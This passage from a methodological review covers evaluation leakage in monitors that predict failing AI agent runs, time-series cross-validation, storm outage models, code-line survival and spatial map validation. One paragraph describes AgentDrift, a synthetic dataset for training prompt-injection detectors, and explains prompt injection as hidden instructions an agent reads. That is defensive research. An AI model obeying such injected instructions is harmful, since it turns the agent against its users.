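A developer with a fixed token budget can use it better in two ways. She can choose which tasks to attempt, which requires knowing how difficult they are, or stop runs that are going badly, which requires information about the run itself. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two by replaying recorded runs. A policy picks a task, draws one of its recorded runs at random and subtracts that run's tokens from the budget. If the run succeeded, the task counts as solved and leaves the pool. The best policy solves the most tasks within the budget.

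Choosing tasks well made a large difference. With two million tokens and the Qwen3.6 runs, taking the tasks in turn solved 53 on average. A policy that started from another model's success rates and updated them as it went solved 162, close to the 173 solved by a policy given the true success rates. All the policies that accounted for token use were given each task's average use from the complete records, which a developer facing new tasks wouldn't have. Difficulty estimates from a different setting can also make the choice of tasks worse. On SWE-rebench, starting with estimates from the SWE-agent runs solved 46.1 tasks, against 52.5 with no prior information.

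To decide which Laguna runs to stop, they used the rebuilt monitor after five turns. They set its threshold on half of the 500 tasks and tested it on the other half. Stopping runs alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks well, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than the policy alone, but every interval included zero.

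They then simulated monitors of known quality to find out how good one must be for stopping runs early to help. The within-task AUROC needed was about 0.84 at a budget of ten million tokens and about 0.93 at five million. Real monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 this early in a run. If a monitor's errors fell mostly on the harder tasks, the AUROC needed rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets from two to ten million tokens, though it did at 25 million. This is plausibly because a policy on a tight budget uses it on tasks the agent nearly always solves, which leaves few bad runs to stop. These thresholds come from a replay and depend on the benchmark and the budget, so they aren't a general standard for monitors.

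### Why weak monitors can still save money

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, got savings from a monitor with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Theirs is a small language model that reads the agent's last three steps at turns 5, 8, 11 and so on. They measured the cost per solved task, which falls only if

g > m + r,

where g is the share of the agents' cost that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake.

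On 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the runs cost $28.44 and the monitoring $0.44, so m was 1.5 per cent. The monitor stopped about 1 per cent of the successful runs. The reported saving of 4.5 per cent per solved task implies g was about 7 per cent, above the 2.5 per cent needed. But the saving came from only about six stopped failures, so it could easily differ on another set of tasks. When a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the same runs, it ranked failures slightly better (0.633 against 0.622), but its checks cost $33.20, more than the runs.

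On a harder set of 213 tasks, the same monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24.2 per cent but stopped 28 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded, so the agent solved 104 tasks instead of 144. That is a good result if there are always more similar tasks to attempt, but a poor one if these particular tasks need to be done.

Liang and colleagues had one run per task for each agent, so their AUROC can't separate task difficulty from how the run is going. They don't need to separate the two for their purpose, since abandoning a run on a hopeless task saves money either way. But a developer who can recognise hopeless tasks in advance would also save the first five turns. Liang and colleagues compared their monitor with step counts and with larger models as judges, but not with a predictor that reads only the task.

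Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tried to make their monitor learn about the run itself. In part of its training, it ranks a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, both at a similar stage, so task difficulty can't distinguish them. The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, which fits the finding that the signal appears late. With a threshold meant to stop 5 per cent of successful runs, it saved 14.6 to 20.4 per cent of tokens across four agents.

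Difficulty still accounts for much of what this monitor catches. With a 15 per cent limit on false alarms, the full version caught 58.1 per cent of one agent's failing runs. A version that saw the task description but none of the recent steps caught 44.9 per cent, though its final scoring rule could also use how far the run had got. Wang and colleagues don't report a within-task AUROC. Their restart experiment gives an idea of how much stopping a run helps when the developer still has to solve the same task. At a 25 per cent limit on false alarms, restarting the stopped runs from scratch raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6 to 66.8 per cent. Offering the new run the abandoned run's code edits raised it to 71.8 per cent, but used 44 per cent more tokens than running every task once.

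### Benchmarks that share tasks across splits

Some agent benchmarks don't hold out tasks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, generated 12,536 artificial runs to train detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They split the runs at random within each category and subject area, so nearly all of the 250 task templates occur in training, validation and test data. They acknowledge this overlap, explain that the score describes new runs of known tasks, and advise anyone interested in new tasks to hold out templates.

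Of the 250 shared templates, 248 occur in all four categories of run, from harmless ones to successful attacks, so recognising the task reveals little about the label. The invented people and companies were a bigger problem. In four of the five subject areas, most of these identities appeared in only one category because of the way the generating jobs ran. A lookup table that found the same identity in the training data and copied its most common category detected attacks with 86.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.8 per cent for always giving the more common answer. In the email runs, where all categories shared the same identities, the lookup did worse than that baseline. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing names with placeholders or holding out whole identities.

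A study can also test monitors on both familiar material and new templates. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used two test sets. The first came from the same collection as the training data, and 26 of its 332 runs shared a task group with training runs. The second, StepShield, used templates that never appeared in training. The paper's own monitor had an AUROC of 0.958 on the first set and 0.940 on StepShield. Two rival monitors trained on the same data had larger drops, from 0.927 to 0.795 and from 0.895 to 0.816. These drops aren't a clean measure of leakage, because the first set measures task failure and StepShield measures policy violations. StepShield was not harder in general, though, since every general-purpose language model tested as a judge scored higher on it.

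StepShield's design also controls for task difficulty. Each run that breaks a rule has a matching run that doesn't, and both stay on the same side of the split. A predictor that used only what the two runs share would give them the same score, so its pooled AUROC would be 0.5. When a benchmark balances outcomes within each task this way, a high pooled score can't come from difficulty alone.

### Which score for which decision

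The right score depends on what the developer will do when the monitor raises an alarm.

| Decision | Score to use | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to attempt, or to give to a stronger model | Pooled AUROC on tasks held out of training | A predictor that reads only the task description |
| Whether to stop a run and try the same task again | Within-task AUROC after a fixed number of turns | Chance, and the level at which stopping starts to pay |
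| Whether to stop a run and give up on the task | Cost per solved task and number of tasks solved, including monitoring costs and lost successes | Skipping the hardest tasks from the start |

A within-task score needs several attempts at each task by the same model, and enough tasks with both outcomes. If an agent solves a task with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For a task the agent solves nine times in ten, this chance is 27 per cent with three attempts and 65 per cent with ten. So if a benchmark has only a few attempts per task, many of a reliable agent's tasks can't contribute to the score.

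The within-task AUROC also leaves out every task that the agent always fails, although stopping early would save the most on those tasks. A monitor with a within-task score of 0.5 may still be useful there, which is a reason to report both scores. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of pairs that come from the same task.

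## Forecasting: when random splits are valid and when gaps are needed

Agent benchmarks contain thousands of runs, so an analyst can hold some of them out. A forecaster often has only one long series, such as a city's daily temperature or a country's hourly electricity demand. The forecaster is predicting the next values in that series, so training on earlier ones is legitimate. With random folds, however, the model also trains on later values, which a forecaster would not have. This does almost no harm for some models but makes the score meaningless for others.

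### What a neighbouring value is worth

Suppose a series has variance 1 and each value has a correlation of 0.8 with the next. Values two steps apart then have a correlation of 0.64, and values h steps apart 0.8^h, if each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus a random shock. A model that copies the value h steps away has an expected squared error of

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8^h = 2(1 − 0.8^h).

| Steps between the values | Error of copying | Error of the best forecast from the past |
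|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

Always predicting the mean gives an error of 1, so copying is worse at four or more steps. As the distance grows, the error of copying approaches 2, because the copied value and the true value become unrelated draws.

With five random folds, 96 per cent of test values have a direct neighbour in the training data, and copying the nearest training value gives an error of about 0.41. That is a fair estimate for forecasting tomorrow by copying today, but the error in forecasting next month is about five times as large.

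Random folds can produce a score that no forecaster could reach, because a model that fits a smooth curve through time can use the values on both sides of a test point. With the best weights on those values, its error is (1 − 0.64)/(1 + 0.64), or 0.22, while the best possible forecast of the next value has an error of 0.36.

### The case for random folds

An autoregressive model predicts each value from the few values just before it, called lags, and doesn't use the date. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that ordinary k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated. In their experiments, k-fold also compared well with testing on the end of the series and with folds that had gaps between them.

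To use random splits on a time series, the analyst first turns the series into a table. Each row has a few consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the answer. The analyst then assigns the rows to folds at random.

1. Each answer y is the sum of a part μ that the past determines and a shock ε that nobody could have predicted.
2. A model trained without this row predicts m. Its squared error is ε² + (μ − m)² + 2ε(μ − m).
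3. The average of ε² is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The average of (μ − m)² measures how far the model is from the best possible forecast, which is what a comparison should reveal.
4. The last term averages zero if the shock in the test row is unrelated to what the model learned from the other rows. If the model has all the lags it needs, its errors are just the shocks, and the shocks in neighbouring rows are uncorrelated.
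5. The score is then, on average, the unavoidable noise plus the model's distance from the best forecast, as it would be on new data.

Tomorrow's row contains today's value as an input, paired with what followed it rather than what led to it, so the model can't use that row to look up today's value.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects to the fourth step. If the test row has a large positive shock, today's value is unusually high. That value is an input in tomorrow's training row, so it affects the coefficient the model estimates. The prediction and the shock in the test row are therefore not strictly independent, even though the shocks are uncorrelated with one another. Lusompa shows that the last term generally doesn't average to zero in a finite series, even when the analyst fits the true model. Only the last row is certain to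 avoid this problem, because all its training data come from earlier.

The objection is correct, but it probably matters little in long series. Lusompa notes that the bias disappears as the series grows, but doesn't estimate its size. For a model with one lag and normally distributed shocks, a series expansion shows that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/T², where T is the number of rows, while the distance from the best forecast shrinks only as 1/T. The bias should be negligible with a thousand rows, but with a few dozen it could change which of two similar models looks better. Lusompa suggests folds made of contiguous blocks for anyone concerned about it.

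### Where the conditions fail

The argument for random splits fails when the model omits a relevant lag. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand from the previous hour and the temperature, but not from the same hour on earlier days. In a holiday week it overestimates the morning rise every day, so its errors that week are correlated. Random folds put other mornings from the same week in the training data. A flexible model can match the held-out morning to these by their similar temperatures and learn the correction. In a real forecast, it couldn't learn this before the first holiday morning.

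The theorem covers only models that use the series' own past, so it also doesn't cover models with outside variables such as temperature. Lusompa's condition for these variables to do no harm is that they are unrelated to past, present and future shocks, and that the shocks are unpredictable. Weather nearly satisfies this in a demand model, since demand doesn't change the weather. A shop's prices violate it if the manager lowers them after a week of poor sales, because next week's price then depends on this week's shock. Lusompa considers the condition unrealistic for most time series.

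Drift is the hardest problem, because it makes the future differ from all the training data. Suppose a series has five equal blocks whose average levels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model predicts the average of its training data. Ignoring the noise within blocks, its squared error depends on the split:

| Test data | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Random rows | 2.0 |
| Each block in turn, training on the other four | 3.1 |
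| Blocks 2 to 5 in turn, training only on earlier blocks | 3.4 |
| Block 5 only | 6.3 |
| The next block, at level 6 | 9.0 |

Random rows give the most optimistic score because the training data surround every test row. Splits in time order are also too optimistic here, because the average of the history lags further behind as the history grows. They still help the analyst find a better model. If she trains only on the latest block, the squared error is 1 both in every time-ordered test and on the next block.

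An analyst can check for missing lags by testing whether the model's errors are correlated over time. Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar*, a function in the R package `forecast`, runs k-fold cross-validation on an autoregressive model with random or blocked folds. It also applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks for correlation among the errors at many lags together, 24 by default. A significant result is a reason not to trust random folds. A non-significant result is weaker evidence that they are valid, particularly in a short series, and the process could still change after the data end.

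### Blocks, gaps and walk-forward tests

If random folds are unsafe, the analyst can hold out contiguous blocks. With a series of 1,000 rows divided into five blocks of 200, she still trains on 800 rows each time and tests every row once, but only the test rows near a block's edges are close to the training data.

She can remove these neighbours too by leaving a gap of unused rows on each side of the test block. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a gap of 20 rows is enough, because 0.8²⁰ is about 0.01. Gaps work only with blocks. If she tested on 200 random rows and dropped every training row within 20 steps of one, the chance that a given row stayed in training would be about 0.8⁴¹, or one in ten thousand, so she would probably have no training data left.

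Financial data is harder to split because an answer often covers a period of time. Suppose a model predicts the change in a share price over the next ten days. The answers for Monday and Tuesday have nine of their ten days in common, even if daily price changes are independent. Purging removes every training row whose answer overlaps in time with an answer in the test block, which here is nine rows on each side.

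An embargo removes more training rows just after the test block, usually a fixed percentage of the data. An embargo of 5 per cent removes 50 of the 1,000 rows. These rows are removed because their inputs are often computed from prices inside the block, and because markets can take time to react to an event. Rows before the block need no embargo, because their inputs come from earlier prices and purging has already removed those whose answers overlap with the block. The financial researcher Marcos López de Prado developed the combination of purging and an embargo in 2017.

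With blocked and purged folds, the model still trains on data from after the test period, whereas in walk-forward testing it trains only on earlier data. The analyst trains on the first block and tests on the second, then trains on the first two and tests on the third, and so on. She can let the training data grow or keep only the most recent stretch, as in the drift example.

The table compares the schemes on the 1,000 rows. The last column shows the error of copying the nearest training value in the example with a correlation of 0.8.

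| Scheme | Training rows | Rows tested | Error of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 800 | 1,000 | 0.41 |
| Blocked folds | 800 | 1,000 | 1.94 |
| Blocked folds, gap of 20 rows | 760–780 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| Purged folds with an embargo of 50 rows | 741–791 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| Walk-forward | 200–800 | 800 | 1.96 |
| Last block only | 800 | 200 | 1.96 |

Most of the benefit comes from holding out whole blocks. The gap adds little in this example because the blocks are much longer than the time over which the series' values stay correlated. A gap matters more when blocks are short or the correlation lasts longer. It removes only 20 to 40 training rows here, but a series whose values stay correlated for 200 steps would lose up to half of its training data to gaps on both sides.

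Walk-forward testing trains its models on an average of 500 rows instead of 800, so the early ones may be much worse than the model the analyst will finally use. It also never tests on the first block. Testing only on the last block avoids training on too little data, but the score then depends on one period. With five years of daily data, the test might contain a single winter, and if it was mild, the score would be a poor guide to cold ones. Having many test rows doesn't make up for this. If the forecast errors themselves had a correlation of 0.8 from one row to the next, 200 rows would have an effective sample size of only about 22.

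The most thorough form of walk-forward testing refits the model before each new event. Guan and Tung did this in their study of League of Legends, refitting about a thousand times for the last fifth of their 5,135 games. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a model that copies yesterday's value would again score 0.4 under this procedure, but this time the score is right because the forecaster has yesterday's value.

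The gap before the test data should match how the forecast will be used. An analyst who predicts seven days ahead doesn't yet know the outcomes for the six days before the one she is predicting, so those six rows must stay out of training. If she predicts only tomorrow, she needs no gap before the test block. An unnecessary gap makes the score too pessimistic if the model relies on recent training data.

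In finance, some analysts also want to test a trading strategy on more than one history. Combinatorial purged cross-validation divides the series into N blocks and holds out every possible choice of k of them. With six blocks and two held out, there are 15 splits, each block is held out in five of them, and the analyst can assemble five complete sequences of test results. This requires fitting the model 15 times, each time on at most two thirds of the data. The five sequences show how much the result depends on the training data, but they all cover the same six periods, so they can't show how the strategy would have done in a crisis that didn't occur in those periods.

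### Correcting the score instead of the split

All these schemes change which rows the model trains on. Rabinowicz and Rosset's *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* instead proposes keeping the random folds and correcting the score. No correction is needed when new cases are related to the training data in the same way as the test cases were, as the first section explained. Otherwise, the analyst corrects the score.

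For squared error, the correction has a simple form when the model is linear in the training answers, which means that each prediction is a weighted sum of them. Linear regression qualifies, and so does copying a neighbour, which gives one value a weight of 1 and all others 0. The corrected score is

cross-validation score + 2 × (A − B).

A is the sum, over the training answers, of each answer's weight times its covariance with the test answer, averaged over the test cases. B is the same quantity calculated with the covariances that will hold when the model is in use.

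The copying model scores 0.4 under random folds, and the covariance between the copied value and the test value is 0.8, so A is 0.8. If the analyst wants to know how well the copied values would predict a separate, unrelated series of the same kind, B is zero and the corrected score is 0.4 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.0, the same as the error of copying from far away. If the new cases are as close to the training data as the test cases were, B is also 0.8 and the correction is zero.

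Rabinowicz and Rosset tested the method on simulated data with 400 observations in eight clusters. The true error on new clusters was 60.0, and the corrected score averaged 60.1 whether they knew or estimated the variances of the cluster effects. They also applied the method to Black Friday purchases, training on 100 customers and predicting the purchases of 900 others. The corrected score and the test on new customers both picked the model that used only the product category, while plain cross-validation picked a different one. Details such as age and gender didn't improve predictions for new customers.

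They argue that this is better than a gap in some ways, because a gap throws away training data, and blocks at the edge of the data force the model to extrapolate, which may not resemble its planned use. But the correction needs an estimate of how strongly every pair of observations is correlated, while a blocked split needs only a rough idea of how far the dependence reaches. With few data, estimating the correlations makes the corrected score noisier. In the simulation with 300 observations, it raised the score's standard deviation from 14.4 to 16.0.

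Yuval and Rosset (2025) extend the method to other models and scores in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*. Their correction covers accuracy, log loss and several other measures, and they adapt it to AUROC by correcting the rates of true and false alarms at each threshold. It measures how much more closely the predictions follow the answers under the split than they will in use. There is usually no formula for this, so they estimate it by simulation. When the target is entirely new groups, the procedure is:

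1. Fit a statistical model of the dependence, such as a random shift for each person.
2. Use it to generate new answers for the existing rows.
3. Retrain the predictive model on the generated answers with the same folds, and record its predictions.
4. Repeat many times and calculate how strongly each row's generated answer varies together with its prediction.

Retraining a neural network hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Yuval and Rosset suggest re-estimating only its last layer, or starting each training run from the network already trained on all the data. They expect both shortcuts to underestimate the correction.

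They tested the first shortcut on a network that detects smiles in celebrity photos. It trained on about 2,000 images of 100 people and had to work on 900 others. Over 200 repetitions, the correction removed most of the gap between the cross-validation score and the error on new people. The second shortcut, tested on Airbnb listings in New York, reduced the bias in accuracy but missed occasional very large values of the log loss. In a simulation with three nested models, plain cross-validation reversed the correct ranking by log loss, and the corrected score recovered it.

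Neither paper solves the forecaster's problem, because the proofs assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Forecasting beyond the end of the series breaks this assumption if time is an input. Rabinowicz and Rosset leave that case to further research, and the 2025 extension deals with clusters and space. The correction is therefore most useful for predicting on new groups when there are too few groups to hold any out. A forecaster who worries about drift still needs to test on data from after the training period.

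### How large the effect is in practice

In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) measured how forecast error changes when an analyst cuts windows from a series before splitting it. They trained a recurrent network (an LSTM) on 1,462 daily temperatures to forecast the next few days from the previous ten. In one version they cut the windows first and divided them into ten contiguous folds. In the clean version they divided the series first and cut windows only inside each part. The table shows the root-mean-square error in ten-fold cross-validation, averaged over repeated runs.

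| Days ahead | Windows cut after splitting | Windows cut before splitting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 2.09 | 1.68 | 19.3% |
| 3 | 2.89 | 2.30 | 20.5% |

With a single split that held out the last fifth of the series, the difference was at most 2.6 per cent, and the clean version had the lower error for forecasts two days ahead.

Leakage probably explains only part of the 19.3 per cent. The folds were contiguous, so with ten-day inputs only about 22 of the 146 windows in each fold, those near the edges of the test block, shared days with training windows. Predicting all of those perfectly would have lowered the root-mean-square error by only about 8 per cent, unless they were much harder than the rest. The clean runs for two days ahead varied far more than the leaking ones, with a standard deviation of 0.47 against 0.012. The leaking network also had a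 lower error for two days ahead than for one, which is implausible for temperature. The results come from one series, so they are better evidence that the order of splitting and cutting windows can matter than of how much it matters.

Most experiments in Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) use 2,047 data sets with independent rows, but a separate one tests time order on 129 data sets that have a column related to time. Roth compared random folds with walk-forward testing on each of these. Because walk-forward models train on fewer rows, Roth added a control that shuffled the rows first, then used the same training and test sizes as the walk-forward test. The difference between the control and the walk-forward test is the effect of time order alone.

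| Data sets | Number | Average AUROC gain from ignoring time order | Share with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency prices | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Other data with genuine timestamps | 14 | +0.023 | 57% |
| Columns that only look like time, such as hours worked per week | 23 | +0.002 | not reported |

Roth included the currency data as a null control, because past prices should hold almost no usable information about future ones. The near-zero result shows that the comparison doesn't create a gap by itself. But random folds can still be unsafe in finance, because labels that cover overlapping periods can leak even if prices are unpredictable.

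The average gain of 0.023 comes from a few data sets with real drift. Eight of the 14 data sets showed a gain, and at least that many would do so about 40 per cent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The largest gain, 0.12, came from 20,000 rows of credit-card fraud data, but the gain on the full data set of about 284,000 rows was only 0.013. If the average used 0.12, replacing it with 0.013 would lower the average to about 0.015. Electricity prices and a drug directory each gained about 0.03.

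Ignoring groups produced a gain of only 0.01 in Roth's study, far less than the drops of about 35 points in balanced accuracy when Aggul held out whole people in EEG data. But Roth could test this on only one data set, of clicks on advertisements, where the rows for each advertisement formed a group. Most public data sets are uploaded without their identifier columns, so a benchmark study can't measure the leak from ignoring groups in them. Roth expects larger effects in data with patient or customer numbers.

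Other mistakes inflated scores more in these benchmarks. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised AUROC by 0.040 on average. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045 in one experiment and by 0.016 for random forests in another. The seed effect almost vanished at 5,000 rows. Choosing among configurations still raised scores at 100,000 rows, but by then the gain mostly reflected real differences between the models. Even if a forecaster carefully separates past from future, repeatedly checking the test period can therefore inflate the score by more than that separation prevents.

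The study also tested the intervals that analysts compute from the spread between folds. Roth set aside half of each data set, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half and checked whether the usual 95 per cent interval contained the score on the held-out half. It did only 55 per cent of the time. Using the standard deviation between folds without dividing it by the square root of five raised this to about 87 per cent. The rows had no deliberate time order, so intervals for a single drifting series are likely to be even less reliable.

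## Storm outages and lines of code: choosing the unit to hold out

A forecaster with one long series only has to decide where to cut it. Other data are harder to split because each event belongs to several groups at once. A power outage happens in a county, in a state and during a storm. A line of code belongs to a file, to a project and to the batch of changes that added it. An analyst can hold out any of these groups, and each choice tests the model for a different use.

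### Power outages by county, state and storm

Before a storm, an electricity company wants to know where the power will fail so it can send repair crews there. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, trained models to predict this using county records from the US East Coast between 2018 and 2023. They kept the 28 dates on which at least 40 counties had unusually many outages. Six had hurricanes, eight had winter storms, and most of the other 14 had thunderstorms or tornadoes. Each row of the data is one county on one date.

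The XGBoost models predicted either the percentage or the number of a county's customers without power. The researchers tried three sets of inputs: weather records, the same records plus tree cover, and the internal output of Prithvi WxC, a large weather model from NASA and IBM. They split the data in three ways, holding out a random fifth of the rows, each of 13 states in turn, or each date in turn.

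With random rows held out, the models explained 44 to 49 per cent of the variance in the percentage and 32 to 36 per cent of the variance in the number. The researchers don't give these figures for the other splits, so the table shows the average size of the error instead.

| Prediction and inputs | Random rows | One state | One date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, weather | 6.0 points | 6.1 points | 7.8 points |
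| Percentage, weather and trees | 5.9 points | 6.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage, Prithvi | 5.5 points | 6.2 points | 8.8 points |
| Customers, weather | 1,807 | 2,186 | 2,766 |
| Customers, weather and trees | 1,796 | 2,235 | 2,675 |
| Customers, Prithvi | 1,720 | 2,530 | 3,347 |

Holding out a state barely changed the error in the percentage when the inputs were weather records. Storms cross state borders, so rows from the same date in other states stayed in the training data. Holding out the date removed them, and the error rose by 30 per cent. For this measure, the random split probably gave a low error because the training data included the same storms, rather than the same places. The number of customers also depends on a county's population, which a model has to estimate without data from that state. The error in this number rose by 21 per cent when a state was held out and by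 53 per cent when a date was held out.

On both measures, the Prithvi inputs gave the lowest error on randomly held-out rows and the highest on a new date. A developer who chose inputs by the random split would have picked the worst ones for the next storm.

A company facing that storm should read the last column, because it has records from its own counties but none from the coming storm. It should also look at the results for its own region and type of storm, because the models consistently beat a simple baseline only for hurricanes, and only on the percentage. That baseline is hard to beat because, as Essus and colleagues describe it, it predicts the average of the test rows, which nobody knows before a storm. A company could make a fairer comparison by using the average of earlier storms as the baseline.

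Some details of the design could move the last column in either direction:

- Two of the dates, 20 and 22 June 2019, are only two days apart. If one weather system caused both sets of outages, holding out one date left part of the same event in training.
- The researchers decided when to stop training by checking random rows from the training data, which share storms with the rest. This is the same tuning problem as with the wheat varieties.
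- The weather records are reconstructions made afterwards. A company would have only a forecast, so its errors would probably be larger.

A low score on new storms may also be due to having few storms to learn from. Essus and colleagues list earlier studies that held out whole storms and explained up to 80 per cent of the variance, using 373 storms in parts of three New England states. Those studies predicted the logarithm of the number of customers, so some of that success may come from distinguishing large areas from small ones.

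### Lines of code that arrive together

Lines of code can be grouped in even more ways. Developers save their changes in batches called commits, and one commit often adds lines to several files. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Pavel Gurov predicted when lines in 120 projects would be removed, either with their whole file or in a commit that deleted more than 20 lines of that file. The model used up to 196 features, all known when the line was added. Gurov scored the model by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that it ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance.

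Gurov used the same model on lines of code added during one half-year and changed only the split. In the forward split, the model trained on lines added before that half-year.

| What the split keeps on one side | Concordance |
|---|---|
| Files | 0.83 |
| Lines deleted in the same event | 0.77 |
| Lines added in the same commit | about 0.75 |
| Directories | about 0.75 |
| Everything before the half-year (forward) | 0.72 |
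| Whole projects | lowest of all |

The investigation began with a related model that predicted whether a line of code would be deleted within 90 days. With the data split by file, it reached an AUROC of 0.92. Gurov did not believe this score, but no feature used information from the future, which is the usual explanation for a score that is too high.

An early draft attributed the leak to shared deletions. Developers often remove a whole feature at once, and 100 events accounted for 44 per cent of the lines that were added in one half-year and deleted within a year. A model that trains on half the lines from such an event could recognise the other half. But when Gurov kept all lines from each deletion event on the same side of the split, the concordance fell only to 0.77. Grouping lines by the commit that added them reduced it further, to about 0.75, even though lines from different commits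 that were later deleted together could still be on both sides. That score is close to the forward score of 0.72, so most of the leak came from lines added together.

Suppose a commit adds a payment page spread over six files, and splitting by file puts three of them in training. All six files share the commit's author, date and size, so the model can recognise the commit in the test data, much as the EEG classifiers recognised patients. Whether the team later drops the page or keeps it, the model can learn from the training lines what happened to the test lines. Grouping by deletion event can't prevent this for surviving lines, because they have no deletion event.

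The two explanations overlap. When lines from a commit are eventually deleted, a single later commit removes about two thirds of them, so grouping lines by either commit also keeps together many of the lines that share the other. The drops of 0.06 and 0.08 therefore can't be added, and the difference between them is small.

Comparing only lines from the same project did not remove the leak. The concordance within projects was 0.71 with a file split and 0.61 with the forward split. The leak was smaller for small local edits, an outcome Gurov modelled separately, where the forward split lowered the concordance by only about 0.06.

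Gurov repeated the forward test at five dates, and the concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, with an average of 0.63. The 0.72 came from the matching half-year, which is the right one for measuring the leak because the test lines are the same, but the average is a better guide for developers to future use.

A team that uses the model on its own project should look at the forward score within projects, because it will apply the model to new commits in a project the model was trained on. A company that sells the tool to new customers should hold out whole projects. The score from that split is lower partly because prediction is harder on an unfamiliar project, so leakage doesn't explain the whole gap between it and the file-split score.

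The best unit for splitting data may differ from the best unit for estimating uncertainty. Gurov's forward split puts the same projects in both the training and test sets, but lines in the same project share its deletion rate. When Gurov accounted for this in a separate analysis of what makes lines last, the confidence intervals for 15 effects became 2.4 to 19 times as wide.

### The dispute over maps

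Unlike storms and commits, a landscape has no natural boundaries. To map a forest's biomass (the weight of its vegetation per hectare), ecologists measure trees in some places, train a model to predict biomass from satellite images and climate data, and then apply it to every square kilometre. Because nearby places resemble each other, ecologists have argued for years about whether to hold out random points or whole blocks of land for testing.

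Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend holding out blocks wherever data contain these kinds of dependence. They simulated 100 landscapes with a species whose abundance depended on four environmental variables. Random folds greatly underestimated the true error, while blocks and buffers (rings of excluded land around each test point) came much closer to it.

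Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, compared random and clustered holdouts using data from 11.8 million trees in central Africa. Their model explained 53 per cent of the variance in biomass when they held out random square kilometres, but 14 per cent when they held out 44 clusters up to 150 km wide. The average error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, close to the 82 they would have got by always predicting the mean. When they removed all training data within 50 km of each test point, the model explained about 15 per cent of the variance, and when they extended that radius beyond 100 km, it explained almost none.

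They also trained a model on only the coordinates of each place, and it did about as well as the one with satellite and climate data. In a separate test, the satellite and climate data alone were enough to locate a place to within about 25 km. The model with those data was apparently using them to infer location, then predicting biomass from the values it had been trained on nearby.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object that holding out blocks measures the wrong error. A map's accuracy is its average error over all the places on it, including those next to a sample. Holding out blocks tests only places far from any sample, so it overestimates the error. They tested this on a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle of the Amazon, treating an existing biomass map as the truth. They drew 500 sample points, trained a model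 and compared its estimated error with its real error over the whole rectangle, repeating this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the points.

Random folds gave nearly unbiased error estimates when the points were spread evenly or at random, but understated the error when the points were clustered. Blocks and buffers overstated the error in every case, buffers more than blocks.

A rough calculation explains the result for spread-out points. If n points lie at random in an area, the average distance from a place to the nearest point is about half the square root of the area per point. For the Amazon rectangle this is

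½ × √(928 × 1,642 / 500) ≈ 28 km.

Ten random folds leave 450 points in training, with each test point about 29 km from the nearest one, so predicting the test points is almost exactly as hard as making the map. The buffers removed all training points within 350 km of a test point.

Each side's simulation supports its own argument because the two defined the true error differently. Roberts and colleagues trained a model on one landscape and defined the true error as its error on the other 99. A new landscape has its own pattern, so knowing the old one's neighbourhoods doesn't help. Wadoux and colleagues defined the true error as the error on the rest of the same landscape, where that knowledge does help. The dispute between Little and Saeb's group over patients came from the same difference.

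Both sides recommend more than their results support. Roberts and colleagues accept that random folds may be fair if the model will predict only within the places, times and groups it was trained on, as is the case for many maps. Wadoux and colleagues say that spatial folds should not be used to assess maps, but their experiment shows that random folds fail for clustered points. Central African data are clustered in this way, with large gaps between dense groups of measurements.

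Wadoux and colleagues also argue that removing a block removes its climate and soils from the training data, so the model has to predict for conditions it wasn't trained on. Ploton and colleagues had partly guarded against this in their test with buffers by using only places whose conditions still fell within the range of the remaining training data. New conditions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, although a place can be within the range of every variable and still have a new combination of values.

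The two kinds of test can both be wrong for a real map. Suppose the error is 56.5 tonnes per hectare close to samples and 82 far from them, as in central Africa. If 90 per cent of a map is close to samples, its overall error is

√(0.9 × 56.5² + 0.1 × 82²) ≈ 60,

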